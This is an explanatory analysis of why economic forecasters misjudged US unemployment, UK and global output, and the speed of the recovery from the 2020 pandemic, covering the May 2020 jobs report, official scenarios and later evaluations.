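Employers in this example dismiss 11 million people. Even in the last week, workers file 2 million unemployment claims, roughly ten times as many as in an ordinary week before the pandemic. Yet employment rises by 2.5 million because 13.5 million people start or resume work. A forecaster who sees the same claims but assumes 3.5 million hires will predict a loss of 7.5 million jobs. The entire 10-million error comes from underestimating hires, which no official weekly series counts. This matters less in ordinary times, when hiring changes slowly from month to month.

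Actual unemployment claims measured job separations less accurately than the hypothetical claims did. S&P Global thought problems with processing and reporting claims might have made the data temporarily less reliable. For example, someone who lost a job in March but whose application went through only in late April would add a claim after the April survey had already counted the job as lost.

The number of people drawing benefits also misled forecasters. It was near 30 million across all programmes, while the household survey found 21.0 million unemployed in May. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2020) warns users against trying to reconcile the two. A law passed in March 2020 let states stop requiring claimants to look for work, but the household survey classes jobless people who are neither looking for work nor expecting to be recalled as outside the labour force. The survey found 9.0 million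 people outside the labour force who wanted a job, and many of them could have been drawing benefits. Pickert and Rockeman (2020) reported a similar warning about weekly claims from Erica Groshen, a former head of the bureau.

Some evidence pointed the other way before 5 June. Lambert reports that the number of people on unemployment insurance had fallen by 3.4 million from its peak of 24.9 million in the week ending 9 May. Kronos, whose software records when about 3.2 million workers clock in, saw hourly work pick up from mid-April. After the report, economists at the investment bank Jefferies said that movement data and small-business openings had pointed to a mid-April trough, and that only unemployment claims had not fitted that pattern. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics told *Fortune* two days before the report that the recession was already over, though he expected job growth in June.

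Some of this is hindsight, because in the week before the report forecasters had to choose between a claims series with decades of history and several new series that nobody had used in a recession. Even so, it is odd that none of the 78 forecasters relied on the new ones.

### Temporary layoffs and the Paycheck Protection Program

Most people who lost their jobs that spring expected to get them back. According to the Associated Press' *5 key takeaways from a surprising jobs report* (2020), 15.3 million people were on temporary layoff in May, 2.7 million fewer than in April. They made up about 73% of the unemployed. The article describes the 2.7 million as people who had returned to their jobs, but the figure is a net change, and the household survey does not record whether people return to the same employer.

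Workers whose factory closes for good can take months to find new jobs, while a restaurant that has shut for six weeks can bring its waiters back in a day. Betsey Stevenson, a former chief economist of the Labor Department, told Bloomberg that Wall Street was used to predicting the job losses of a typical recession, "not one in which people are temporarily sent home en masse".

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for Congress, wrote in May that many of the layoffs looked temporary, so businesses could recall people fairly quickly (CBO 2020). But it could not tell from this when the recalls would happen, and it expected the big improvement to come only after the third quarter.

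The Paycheck Protection Program gave employers another reason to bring people back early. It lent money to small businesses and forgave the loans of those that used the money to keep or rehire staff, initially for eight weeks. Bloomberg suggested that economists' models had not fully accounted for the program.

The programme affected the two surveys differently. The payroll survey counts anyone who receives pay for any part of the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, even if they are sitting at home. If a closed restaurant used its loan to put ten idle waiters back on the payroll, that survey would gain ten jobs. The household survey should still count the waiters as unemployed on temporary layoff, paid or not, because the pandemic kept them from working in the survey week. The programme could therefore raise the jobs figure without lowering a correctly measured unemployment rate.

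Restaurants added 1.4 million of May's 2.5 million jobs. Michelle Meyer of Bank of America thought this might be a sign that the loans were working. But restaurants were also reopening in many states, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gain was due to the loans rather than reopening.

### The classification error

The reported unemployment rate of 13.3% was too low, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledged in the report. Its interviewers ask people who have a job but did no work in the past week why they were absent. If the business had closed because of the pandemic, interviewers were supposed to record a layoff and then ask whether the person expected to be recalled and could return to work. The answers determine whether the person counts as unemployed. Many interviewers instead recorded "other reasons", which skips these questions and counts the person as employed.

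In May, 5.4 million people were absent from work for "other reasons", compared with an average of 549,000 in the previous four Mays. Counting all of the extra 4.9 million as unemployed raises the number of unemployed people from 20.5 million to 25.4 million, in a labour force of 158.0 million. The unemployment rate rises from 13.0% to 16.1% before seasonal adjustment, and from 13.3% to 16.4% after it. Marketplace (2020) used the bureau's rounded correction of 3 percentage points and arrived at 16.3%.

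The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2020) later explained that 16.4% was an upper bound, because some people were correctly classified under "other reasons", such as business owners whose firms had closed, and some of the misclassified would not have expected a recall or been free to return. The bureau did not correct the official rate because interviewers had never asked these people the follow-up questions, and because changing answers based on assumptions could look like manipulation. Critics still questioned the figures, but Groshen (2020) rejects their charges in *Will the True Unemployment Rate Please Stand Up?*

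The same error had a larger effect in April, when the bureau's upper bound for the unemployment rate was 19.5%, compared with the published 14.7%. How much of the forecasters' miss remains after correcting for the error therefore depends on whether the comparison uses the level of unemployment or its change.

| | Consensus forecast | Published | Corrected (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, May | 19.5% | 13.3% | 16.4% |
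| Forecast error | | −6.2 points | −3.1 points |
| Change since April | +4.8 points | −1.4 points | −3.1 points |
| Error in the change | | −6.2 points | −7.9 points |

Correcting the published unemployment rate for May halves the forecast error for that month. If April's rate is corrected too, the error in the forecast change from April to May grows, because the true rate probably fell by more than the published one. The payroll forecast error of 10 million jobs is unaffected, since those figures come from employers.

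The payroll forecast offers a simple explanation for the consensus of 19.5%. If 7.5 million more people had lost their jobs and all had stayed in a labour force of 158 million, the unemployment rate would have risen by 4.7 points, to 19.4%. The consensus also happens to equal April's corrected rate. An economist who thought that nothing had changed since April, and that interviewers would stop making the mistake, would have forecast the same figure, but the payroll explanation is simpler.

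The error could not have inflated the household survey's count of people who actually worked that week, which is total employment minus those absent. That count rose by 7.3 million, from 121.8 million in April to 129.1 million in May, compared with April-to-May increases of between 0.3 and 1.9 million in the four previous years. It also excludes idle workers on subsidised payrolls, so most of the rebound was real. Only 67% of the sampled households responded, compared with 83% before the pandemic, which could have distorted the figures somewhat but hardly enough to account for the rise.

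Brookings (2020) tracked individual respondents from month to month and found that many who were potentially misclassified in April had a different status in May. So the 4.9 million people potentially misclassified in May were not simply the same people as in April.

### A range with the outcome outside it

All 78 payroll forecasts were too low. This would practically never happen if the economists' errors were independent and each forecast was as likely to be too high as too low. Their errors clearly had a common source. They had looked at the same jobless claims and made much the same assumption about hiring. They may also have copied one another, but that isn't needed to explain the miss.

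The spread of the forecasts did not show how large their shared error might be. The highest forecast was 6.7 million above the median. In a group of 78 drawn from a normal distribution, the highest value is typically about 2.4 standard deviations above the middle, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 million. The outcome was 10 million above the median, or 3.6 standard deviations. Using the spread to measure uncertainty would have put the chance of a gain that large at about 1 in 6,000.

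If instead all the forecasts share an error with a standard deviation of 6 million, and each also has its own error with a standard deviation of 2.8 million, the whole range falls on one side of the outcome about a quarter of the time. Polling twice as many economists would reduce that only to about a fifth, because more forecasts widen the range slowly and don't reduce the shared error.

The 6 million figure could not have come from the group's past record either, because the group's largest miss in 24 years was 318,000. Getting it would have required each economist to say how unsure they were, and the poll reported only their point forecasts.

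### The St. Louis Fed's 32%

A much higher unemployment forecast had circulated since 24 March, when Miguel Faria-e-Castro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, published what he called a back-of-the-envelope estimate for the end of the second quarter. VoxEU (2020) reprinted it. The calculation has four steps.

1. In February the labour force was 164.5 million and unemployment was 3.5%, so 5.76 million people were unemployed.
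2. One colleague had counted 66.8 million workers in occupations at high risk of layoff, based on whether the work was essential, whether people could do it off-site and whether it was salaried. Other colleagues had counted 27.3 million in occupations with close physical contact.
3. The average of the two counts is 47.05 million, which he took as the number of layoffs.
4. Adding the 5.76 million gives 52.81 million unemployed, or 32.1% of the labour force.

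He assumed that the labour force would stay the same size and that nobody unemployed in February would find work. He also warned that the estimate ignored workers sent home on full pay and any government help. Three days later, the law that created the Paycheck Protection Program took effect. The third step is the weakest, because both counts are of workers exposed to layoff, and averaging them does not give the share whom employers would dismiss.

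Faria-e-Castro gave a range of 10.5% to 40.6%, but both ends mistakenly leave out the 5.76 million people who were already unemployed. The lower end assumes 17.3 million layoffs, which is the 27.3 million minus 10 million workers in education and health care, and the upper end assumes 66.8 million. Dividing these by 164.5 million gives 10.5% and 40.6%. Including the people already unemployed, as the central estimate does, gives a range of 14.0% to 44.1%. The published rate for June, the end of the quarter, was 11.1%, which is below the corrected range. The upper-bound rates for April and May, 19.5% and 16.4%, are near the bottom of it.

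A week before the May jobs report, St. Louis Fed president James Bullard defended the estimate of 47 million in *Assessing Second-Quarter Unemployment amid the Pandemic* (2020). Initial claims since the original post had reached 40.8 million, which he described as approaching the estimate. But that total still included everyone who had gone back to work. Unemployment was 15.2 million higher in May than in February. Adding the 4.9 million people who may have been misclassified and about 6 million who had left the labour force makes 26 million. The other 15 million or so claims must have come from people already back at work, or from repeated or rejected applications.

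Bullard also argued that workers whom the Paycheck Protection Program paid to stay at home are unemployed in the economic sense. That is a reasonable way to measure idle labour, but the March post was meant to estimate the unemployment rate.

### Forecasts for the end of the year

The main American institutions, like the panels of economists, overestimated unemployment for the last quarter of 2020. Unemployment averaged 6.8% that quarter. It was 6.7% in December, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2021).

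| Published, 2020 | Forecaster | Unemployment, fourth quarter | Error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Philadelphia panel | 3.6% | +3.2 |
| May | Philadelphia panel | 11.0% | −4.2 |
| May | CBO | 11.5% | −4.7 |
| June | Federal Reserve policymakers | 9.3% | −2.5 |
| July | CBO | 10.5% | −3.7 |
| August | Philadelphia panel | 9.5% | −2.7 |
| November | Philadelphia panel | 7.0% | −0.2 |

GlobeSt (2020) reported the Congressional Budget Office's May figure. The July figure comes from the office's *An Update to the Economic Outlook* (2020), and the Federal Reserve's figure comes from its *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2020).

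The CBO's first forecast had been too low. On 2 April it expected unemployment to exceed 10% in the second quarter, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2020). Later that month the Congressional Budget Office (2020) forecast an average of 15% in both the second and third quarters, and in May it raised the third-quarter figure to 16%. It expected payroll loans to run out, demand for workers to stay weak, and people who had stopped looking for work to start again and count as unemployed. Unemployment actually averaged 13.0% in the second quarter and 8.8% in the third.

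The CBO's July forecast is harder to excuse than its May one. It used information up to 26 June, three weeks after the bureau had reported a fall in unemployment to 13.3%, but still projected a peak of over 14% in the third quarter. The June rate, published on 2 July, was 11.1%. The CBO has to assume that current laws will stay in place, so its May forecast assumed that the payroll loans would cover only eight weeks. Congress extended that to 24 weeks in early June, so this assumption doesn't explain much of the error in the July forecast.

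Part of the gap between the CBO's 10.5% and the Fed's 9.3% may arise because the CBO reports an average of the possible outcomes, while Fed policymakers report the one they consider most likely. Somebody who saw a 70% chance of 9% unemployment and a 30% chance of 14% would give 9% as the most likely rate and 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 14 = 10.5% as the average. Most Fed policymakers did think unemployment was more likely to end up above their forecast than below it. It ended up below, so using the average moved the CBO further from the outcome.

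The Fed's policymakers were right to be unusually uncertain about their June 2020 forecasts. All of them rated their uncertainty as higher than the average of the past 20 years, which had never happened since these projections began in 2007. Their forecasts of fourth-quarter unemployment ranged from 7.0% to 14.0%, more than three times as wide as any range for a similar horizon from 2007 to 2009, but the outcome of 6.8% was still just outside. Past errors would have been an even worse guide to the uncertainty. Summer forecasts of unemployment at the end of the same year had typically missed by 0.4 points, and the June 2020 median missed by 2.5.

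The Philadelphia panel expected a slow recovery. Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) reports a 65% chance that unemployment would average 10% or more over the year. Given the known rates for January to April, a 10% average required at least 11.7% over the other eight months. Those months averaged 8.9% and the full year 8.1%, according to Ballotpedia's *U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics releases December 2020 unemployment data* (2021). The August median forecast for the year, 9.0% in Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020), was still too high.

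Unemployment figures make the recovery look more complete than it was. The bureau's release, reprinted in The Pine Tree's *Economy Ads 49,000 Jobs in January*, shows that payrolls in January 2021 were still 9.9 million below their February 2020 level. The number of unemployed people had risen by only about 4.4 million. Much of the difference was people who had stopped looking for work, so forecasters who expected a weak job market were less wrong than their unemployment errors suggest.

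### New Zealand

American unemployment soared and then fell faster than forecasters expected, but New Zealand's never soared. When New Zealand entered its strictest lockdown in March 2020, the consensus was that unemployment would peak at between 9% and 11%, according to a column by Liam Dann in the NZ Herald. The rate was 4.9% in the last quarter of the year.

| Forecast for the last quarter of 2020 | Unemployment | Error, points |
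|---|---|---|
| Market economists, a week before the release | 5.6% | −0.7 |
| Treasury | 6.4% | −1.5 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 6.6% | −1.7 |

The market economists had expected a rise, so they were wrong about the direction as well. Dann thinks the Treasury and the central bank did worse mainly because they publish less often and had fewer chances to revise. That does not explain why economists who could revise every week were still too pessimistic after at least six months of better-than-expected data.

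Dann gives most of the credit to government support for jobs, which came quickly and worked better than anyone had expected. People who felt secure in their jobs kept spending. New Zealand also spent less time in lockdown than the Treasury's most optimistic models had assumed, so part of the early error came from misjudging the virus rather than the labour market. Export prices and construction were also strong, and residents who could not travel abroad spent some of their travel money at home. This is a columnist's judgment, and Dann does not estimate how much each factor contributed.

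## Official scenarios in Britain, the OECD and the IMF

Forecasters in the spring of 2020 had to guess how long lockdowns would last. Several official bodies decided they could not base a single forecast on that guess and published scenarios instead.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which is independent of ministers, makes the British government's official economic forecasts. The lockdown of 23 March made its latest forecast, finished in mid-February, out of date. According to the OBR's *Coronavirus analysis*, the government would decide how long the lockdown lasted, and the OBR had no basis for predicting it. In April it therefore published one "reference scenario", and would not say whether the outcome was more likely to be better or worse than this.

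In July the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) had another reason to publish scenarios instead of a forecast. Its forecasts follow a legal framework in which the Treasury shares its plans on an agreed timetable. The OBR asked for a similar arrangement in May, but the Treasury declined because events were moving too fast. The OBR's *Fiscal sustainability report* (2020) therefore contained three scenarios and left out a large relief package that the chancellor had announced six days before publication.

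The Bank of England replaced its usual forecast in May with an "illustrative scenario". The OECD published two scenarios in June and called them equally probable. The IMF kept its main forecast and published alternative scenarios alongside it.

### What a scenario claims

A scenario applies only if its assumptions hold, while a point forecast has to weigh everything that might happen. Suppose an economist expects output to fall by 13% if a lockdown lasts three months and by 7% if it lasts one, and gives each length a 50% chance. The point forecast is then 0.5 × (−13) + 0.5 × (−7) = −10%. If the lockdown lasts three months and output falls by 9%, the forecast is only 1 point too low, but the three-month scenario is 4 points too low. The small forecast error hides how much the economist overestimated the damage from a three-month lockdown.

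Scoring a scenario therefore means separating the error that comes from failed assumptions from the error in judging their effects.

### The OBR's April scenario

The OBR assumed a full lockdown from April to June, a gradual lifting from July to September, no new restrictions in the autumn and no lasting damage. On these assumptions, output would fall by 35% in the second quarter, then regain half the loss in the third and the rest in the fourth. Output would be 12.8% lower in 2020 than in 2019, and would grow by 17.9% in 2021.

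The OBR reached the 35% figure by adding up estimates for 16 industries. For each industry, it estimated how many people were key workers or could work from home, and allowed for childcare and illness. The table compares some of the results, taken from OBR (2020), with what happened.

| Sector | Share of economy | Scenario, second quarter | Outcome, April unless stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 5.8% | −90% | Much smaller fall |
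| Accommodation and food | 2.8% | −85% | −92% |
| Construction | 6.1% | −70% | −35% (whole quarter) |
| Information and communication | 6.6% | −45% | About −10% |
| Public administration | 4.9% | −20% | Little change |
| Agriculture | 0.7% | 0% | About −17% |
| Health and social care | 7.5% | +50% | Fell |
| Whole economy | 100% | −35% | −25% |

The outcomes for agriculture and for information and communication are calculated from the scenario and the errors reported in the OBR's December 2021 review, *Forecasting sectoral output during the pandemic*. The OBR had expected health output to jump as coronavirus patients arrived, but measured output fell because family doctors saw fewer people and hospitals postponed operations. It had expected school closures to wipe out most education output, but the statistics office counted remote lessons as output.

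The health error by itself made the scenario too optimistic, because the assumed 50% rise in a sector with 7.5% of the economy would have added 3.75 points to output, and that rise did not happen. Since the total loss in April was still 10 points smaller than in the scenario, the OBR must have overestimated the losses in other sectors by about 14 points of GDP or more.

### Wrong about the lockdown, or about its effect?

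England's full lockdown ended on 13 May, after about seven weeks, though the government lifted the remaining restrictions slowly. The next table compares the scenario with the output levels that the Office for National Statistics first published for each quarter.

| Level of output, last quarter of 2019 = 100 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
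| OBR scenario, April 2020 | 100 | 65 | 82.5 | 100 |
| Outcome | 98 | 78 | 90 | 92 |

Whyte (2020) reported in *August 2020 GDP Tracker* that the first official estimate of the second-quarter fall in output was 20.4%. Because output had already fallen in March, it was then 22% below its level at the end of 2019. The scenario was therefore 13 percentage points too low.

April was the only calendar month spent wholly in full lockdown, so it gives the best test of the estimated effect. Output that month was 25% below its February level, compared with 35% in the scenario. If the full lockdown had lasted all quarter and done the same damage each month, output for the quarter would also have been about 25% below February. By this calculation, the OBR's overestimate of the effect accounts for 10 points of the 13-point error and the shorter lockdown for 3. Correcting for the length first gives 9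 points for the effect and 4 for the length, so most of the error came from the effect in either case.

In its note, the OBR reported an OECD calculation that lockdown would initially cut British output by 26%, and said that readers who preferred a figure of 25% could scale its scenario down. Doing so gives a fall of about 9% for the year, which is closer than the OBR's scenario to the first published figure of 9.9%.

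That match was partly luck, because the scenario's fourth quarter was 8 points too high. England went back into lockdown in November, which the OBR had assumed would not happen, but output in October was already about 8% below its February level. The OBR's larger mistake was to assume that activity would return to normal as soon as the rules allowed.

The scenario's unemployment rate of 10% in the second quarter was also far too high, even though the OBR had included the furlough scheme. Under the scheme, the government paid 80% of the wages of idle workers, and the OBR assumed that it would cover about 30% of employees.

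| Published | What the OBR called it | GDP, 2020 | Peak unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Reference scenario | −12.8% | 10% |
| July 2020 | Central scenario | −12.4% | 12% |
| November 2020 | Central forecast | −11.3% | 7.5% |
| March 2021 | Central forecast | | 6.5% |
| Outcome | | −9.9% | Just over 5% |

Part of the OBR's July error in unemployment came from its assumption that the furlough scheme would close in the autumn and that 15% of the workers still on it would become unemployed. The government extended the scheme instead. In March 2021, after a further extension, the OBR still expected unemployment to peak more than a percentage point too high.

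### The Bank of England and the National Institute

The Bank of England's scenario, in its *Monetary Policy Report* of May 2020, assumed that restrictions would stay in place until early June and then ease until the end of September. Output would fall by 3% in the first quarter and 25% in the second. The second-quarter fall was 10 percentage points smaller than in the OBR's scenario, but the fall for the year was larger, at 14%, because the Bank expected a slower recovery.

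The Bank of England's assumption about restrictions was closer to events than the OBR's, since many did last into June and ease over the summer. The fall in GDP was still almost 5 percentage points smaller than in the Bank's scenario in the second quarter and 4 points smaller over the year, so the Bank also overestimated the effect of the restrictions, or how long people would stay cautious after they eased.

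The National Institute of Economic and Social Research, an independent British institute, by contrast underestimated the fall in output. The "main-case scenario" in its *Prospects for the UK economy* that spring had output falling by 7% in 2020, about 3 points less than the actual fall.

### The OECD's two waves

The OECD's first scenario assumed that the virus would fade after the spring, and its second assumed a new wave and new lockdowns before the end of the year. The outcomes below are the first published figures.

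| Growth in 2020 | One wave | Two waves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | −6.0% | −7.6% | −3.5% |
| United States | −7.3% | −8.5% | −3.5% |
| Euro area | −9.1% | −11.5% | −6.8% |
| United Kingdom | −11.5% | −14.0% | −9.9% |
| China | −2.6% | −3.7% | 2.3% |

Europe and America did have a second wave, but output there still fell by less than in the OECD's scenario without one. China had no large second wave, so its output should be compared with the same scenario, which was almost 5 percentage points too low. The OECD had overestimated the damage from the spring or underestimated the speed of the summer recovery.

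It also overestimated the effect of a second wave. Its scenarios for Britain with and without one differed by 2.5 points of annual output. Nearly all of that difference would have fallen in the fourth quarter, so it amounts to about 10% of that quarter's output. British output rose slightly in the fourth quarter, despite a month of lockdown in England.

The autumn rules were milder, which explains part of the difference; building sites stayed open, for example. But people had also learned to live and trade under restrictions. According to Google data used in the National Institute's *UK economic outlook*, visits to shops, restaurants and places of recreation fell by four-fifths in the first national lockdown, to 20% of normal, and by half in the second, from 70% to 35% of normal.

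Restaurants sold more takeaways, offices improved their arrangements for working from home, and shoppers moved online. The OBR's projections for the lockdowns of November 2020 and January 2021 allowed for some of this, but businesses and customers adapted more than it had assumed both times.

### The IMF's alternatives

The IMF published alternative scenarios with every forecast from April 2020. That month's three scenarios were all worse than the baseline forecast. In the first, measures to contain the virus lasted about 50% longer than in the baseline, and world output in 2020 was 3% lower. In the second, a new outbreak came in 2021. The third combined the two and left output in 2021 about 8% below the baseline.

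The first scenario matched the course of the epidemic better than the baseline, which assumed the pandemic would fade in the second half of the year. But it implied that world output would fall by about 6%, and the baseline's 3% was much closer to the actual fall. Like the OECD, the IMF's staff got a less accurate estimate from the more realistic assumption because they overestimated how much restrictions would reduce output.

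In later rounds the IMF usually gave one scenario better than its main forecast and one worse. Loungani and colleagues welcomed this but found that few people would have noticed, because the scenarios were in a special box inside the report. The executive summary and the chief economist's opening remarks to the press, which most journalists rely on, hardly mentioned them and gave less space to scenarios and risks than during the global financial crisis. Journalists' questions and headlines therefore focused on changes to the main forecast.

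The IMF's April chapter warned on its opening page that "Risks of a worse outcome predominate," but the numbers showing how much worse the outcome could be did not appear anywhere so prominent.

The evaluators contrasted this with the OECD's June report, which had no main forecast for reporters to lead with. Reporters remarked on this unusual step and discussed both scenarios. This compares only one report with many, but it suggests that a baseline draws attention away from the scenarios published with it.

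The evaluators also found the IMF's scenarios hard to check. Its model of the G20 economies did not include lockdowns, so staff had to represent a longer lockdown as a mixture of other shocks. The reports did not always separate the shocks staff had assumed from the model's results. The charts showed each scenario as a deviation from the baseline, which makes it hard to tell whether output would shrink or just grow more slowly. The evaluators preferred the Reserve Bank of Australia's charts, which plot the path of output itself.

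### How the press and politicians read them

Most reports of the OBR's April scenario mentioned its conditions somewhere. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay mentioned the three-month lockdown in its first sentence, but later described the figures as a downgrade to the March forecast. The Independent's headline was *Coronavirus lockdown could see 35% hit to UK GDP, Treasury forecaster warns*, and the article first used the word "scenario" in its second paragraph (Chu, 2020). The trade magazine Building reported that construction output could collapse by 70%.

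The IMF published its April forecast on the same day. Horti (2020), in *Evening summary*, wrote of "a tale of two forecasts" but corrected himself, since the OBR's was a "reference scenario".

Others used the scenario to argue about policy. Lambert (2020), in *The OBR's warning of a disastrous recession shows why the lockdown cannot last long*, published in the British political weekly the New Statesman, relied on the OBR's rule of thumb that each month of full lockdown takes about 3% off the year's GDP. A 35% loss of output for one month is 2.9% of a year's output. But the rule compares a lockdown with a country that has no restrictions, and is little guide to output in a country that lifts them while the virus is spreading.

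The OBR attributed about 90% of the loss to public health restrictions, citing a survey of past epidemics and a 2008 World Bank simulation. In that simulation, deaths caused 12% of the cost, illness and absence from work 28%, and people's efforts to avoid infection 60%. The last figure covers voluntary caution as well as government orders, and reopening shops does not remove that caution. The OBR also warned that weaker measures would have meant greater losses from illness.

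The same article called the scenario's 13% fall in 2020 optimistic, and quoted a former Treasury official who agreed. Output fell by less than that, but the official was right about 2021, when it grew by well under half of the 18% in the scenario.

Journalists also described later scenarios in the language of forecasts. In July The Independent reported that the OBR was "now seeing" unemployment peak at 12%, a figure from a scenario the OBR had declined to call the most likely. In November The Telegraph ran a column saying that in the OBR's optimistic scenario the crisis "is forecast" to leave the economy's potential unharmed.

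The same month, Prime Minister Boris Johnson attacked the OBR's "gloomy" data, according to Gye (2020). By then the OBR was calling its central case a forecast, though its chair, Richard Hughes, stressed the "unprecedented uncertainty" around it. The forecast proved too pessimistic, as Johnson had suggested, and in March the OBR brought forward its date for a full recovery by six months, to the second quarter of 2022.

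### Can a scenario be wrong?

The argument for scenarios is that nobody knew enough to justify a single forecast. In July 2020 the OBR wrote that there was "no good basis" for judging how likely its three scenarios were. It could still use them to estimate the cost of the furlough scheme and the range of government borrowing, and between reports it compared each month's tax receipts with the April scenario. Borrowing in 2020–21 was between the July report's upside and central scenarios.

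Critics object that forecasters who attach no probabilities to their scenarios cannot be wrong, because they can point to the upside scenario if output recovers quickly and the downside scenario if it recovers slowly. Without stated probabilities, nobody can test calibration or calculate a Brier score.

The objection is sound for a set of scenarios taken together, but each scenario is still a conditional claim that events can refute. The OBR's claim that a month of full lockdown would cut output by 35% was wrong, and so was the OECD's claim about a second wave. All three of the OBR's July scenarios had output falling by more than 10% in 2020, while the first published figure was a slightly smaller fall of 9.9%.

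The OECD called its two scenarios equally likely, which in effect gave each a 50% probability. Taken literally, that means world growth would be either −6.0% or −7.6%, with no chance of anything else. The IMF's evaluators scored the average, −6.8%, which was 3.3 points too low. The OECD cannot have meant the probabilities so literally, but it did not say in its report how far growth might differ from either path.

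Forecasters could state probabilities that spring, and the Philadelphia Fed's panel did so fairly well in May. The Bank of England normally publishes fan charts, which show a range of probabilities around its forecast, but it left them out in May, when readers most needed them. The OBR had good reason not to predict how long the government would keep the lockdown in place. It had less reason to give a single figure for the economic damage from each month of lockdown, since its own note listed estimates for Britain and France ranging from about a quarter to more than a third.

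The OBR later evaluated one of its scenarios as if it were a forecast. Each year it compares its five-year-old forecast with the outcome, and in 2026 it would normally have used the one from March 2020. The *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) assessed the July central scenario instead, because the March forecast predated the lockdown. Real GDP had been between the central and upside paths, which suggests that the OBR had assumed too much lasting damage, though later shocks and high immigration make the comparison less clear.

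The OBR's three July scenarios differed in the speed of recovery and the lasting damage, which it considered uncertain, but all used the same path for inflation. In the central scenario, consumer prices rose by 7.7% over the period to 2024–25, whereas they actually rose by 23.8%.

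## The speed of the recovery and the rise in inflation

Most official forecasters in rich countries, including the OBR in its July 2020 scenarios, expected a slow recovery and low inflation. The recovery was quick, and American inflation later reached a forty-year high. The two mistakes were connected, because forecasters gave the slow recovery they expected as their main reason for predicting low inflation.

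In *Macroeconomic policies and OECD policy advice during the COVID-19 pandemic*, OECD economists Koelle, Kwak and Brunnengräber (2026) found both mistakes in the organisation's own forecasts. They compared the four editions of its *Economic Outlook* from June 2020 to December 2021 with later data.

### A recovery in five quarters

Output in the average OECD country regained its pre-pandemic level in about the second quarter of 2021, five quarters after the pandemic began. In December 2020, OECD staff had expected that to take until late 2022, about six quarters longer. By the end of 2021, output was back on its pre-pandemic trend.

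| Average OECD country | As published at the time | Latest data |
|---|---|---|
| Output, third quarter of 2020 (late 2019 = 100) | 94.8 (December 2020) | 96.2 |
| Output, first quarter of 2021 | 3% below the pre-pandemic level (May 2021) | Less than 1% below |
| Return to the pre-pandemic level | Late 2022 (forecast of December 2020) | About the second quarter of 2021 |

Koelle and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that forecasters relied on the wrong historical comparisons. In June 2020 the OECD compared the health emergency to the influenza of 1918–19, and the economic crisis to the financial crisis of 2008 and the Great Depression. After 2008, the average member country took more than three years to regain its previous level of output. The December 2020 forecast that recovery would take almost three years is close to that.

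The comparison was poor because output fell for a different reason in 2020, when governments closed businesses that could later reopen and paid many of their workers in the meantime. The OECD's December 2021 edition credited the unexpectedly strong recovery above all to the rapid vaccine rollout. That rollout had barely begun when the staff made their forecast a year earlier, so part of their error came from medical rather than economic developments.

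Koelle and colleagues suggest that country forecasts may also have missed how closely the recoveries coincided. If the economist for each country assumes that its trading partners will recover slowly, every export forecast will be too low, and the errors reinforce one another.

### Starting from the wrong place

The second cause is that early official figures understated output. A forecast of the level of output multiplies the latest measured level by expected growth:

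forecast level = measured level × (1 + g)ʰ,

where g is growth per quarter and h the number of quarters ahead. If the measured level is 1.5% too low, the forecast will also be 1.5% too low, even if the forecaster is exactly right about growth.

The December 2020 forecast started with output at 94.8 and had it returning to 100 in the last quarter of 2022, which requires growth of about 0.6% a quarter. From the revised starting figure of 96.2, the same growth would have brought output back to 100 in the second quarter of 2022, so better data would have removed about two of the six quarters of error. The other four came from underestimating growth, which was actually about 1.3% a quarter. Koelle and colleagues call the faulty data a main factor, but on this calculation the data account for only about a third of the December error.

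By May 2021, errors in the official data mattered more. The data showed output in the average country 3% below its pre-pandemic level, when the true gap was less than 1%. Growth in the first quarter of 2021 had been about 5% annualised, almost twice the official estimate at the time. Slovenia's growth figure later rose from 6% to 18.1%, and Costa Rica's from 4.4% to 16.6%.

Statistical offices took more than two years to fully correct the errors in their early GDP figures, so nobody can blame forecasters for relying on those figures. But forecasters could have allowed for such errors in their ranges, because a range that treats the latest GDP figure as exact is too narrow even when the forecaster's view of the future is sound.

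### How forecasters had handled earlier recoveries

In April 2020, An and Loungani published evidence in *There Will Be Growth in the Spring* that favored more caution about the recovery. They identified every year since 1990 in which a country's output fell and found 436 recessions, of which 291 ended within a year and 145 continued into a second. They then checked what the IMF had forecast for the second year in four successive reports.

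| IMF forecast made in | Recessions that ended within a year: share forecast correctly | Recessions that continued: share forecast correctly | Share of all "recovery" forecasts that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the first year | 92% | 9% | 67% |
| October of the first year | 92% | 21% | 70% |
| April of the second year | 87% | 48% | 77% |
| October of the second year | 89% | 58% | 81% |

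The forecasts in the first row contained almost no information about whether a recovery would come. IMF staff forecast a recovery in 92% of the cases where one came and in 91% of the cases where none did. When they forecast a recovery, it came 67% of the time, which is also how often recoveries came overall. Someone who always forecast a recovery would have done as well.

Private forecasters tended to predict quick recoveries too. For the 151 recessions that Consensus Economics also covered, its April average forecast was right for 103 of the 109 quick recoveries but only one of the 42 longer recessions.

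The errors were also large. In the 132 cases where the IMF's first April forecast wrongly predicted growth, the outcome was on average 8.4 percentage points lower than forecast. Across all 436 recessions, that forecast was too high by 1.9 points, and in advanced economies by 1.3 points.

Correcting the 2020 forecasts for forecasters' usual optimism would have made them worse. In April 2020 the IMF forecast American growth of 4.7% for 2021. Subtracting the usual 1.3 points of optimism gives 3.4%, but the first published figure was 5.7%, so the correction would have more than doubled the error. Foroni and colleagues had the same problem when they used the errors of 2008 to correct their models.

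Nearly all forecasters in 2020 correctly predicted growth in 2021, but they were wrong about its speed. An and Loungani's test also could not have detected this mistake, because it counted any growth in the second year as a recovery. If output falls from 100 to 94 and then rises by 1%, their test classifies the recession as V-shaped, though output is still 5% below where it began.

The two economists advised governments to plan for both the forecast recovery and a second year of recession. They pointed to 2010, when forecasts of strong growth encouraged many rich countries to cut their deficits too early. In VoxEU, they added that, judging by past performance, forecasters would not be reasonably sure about 2021 until around October of that year.

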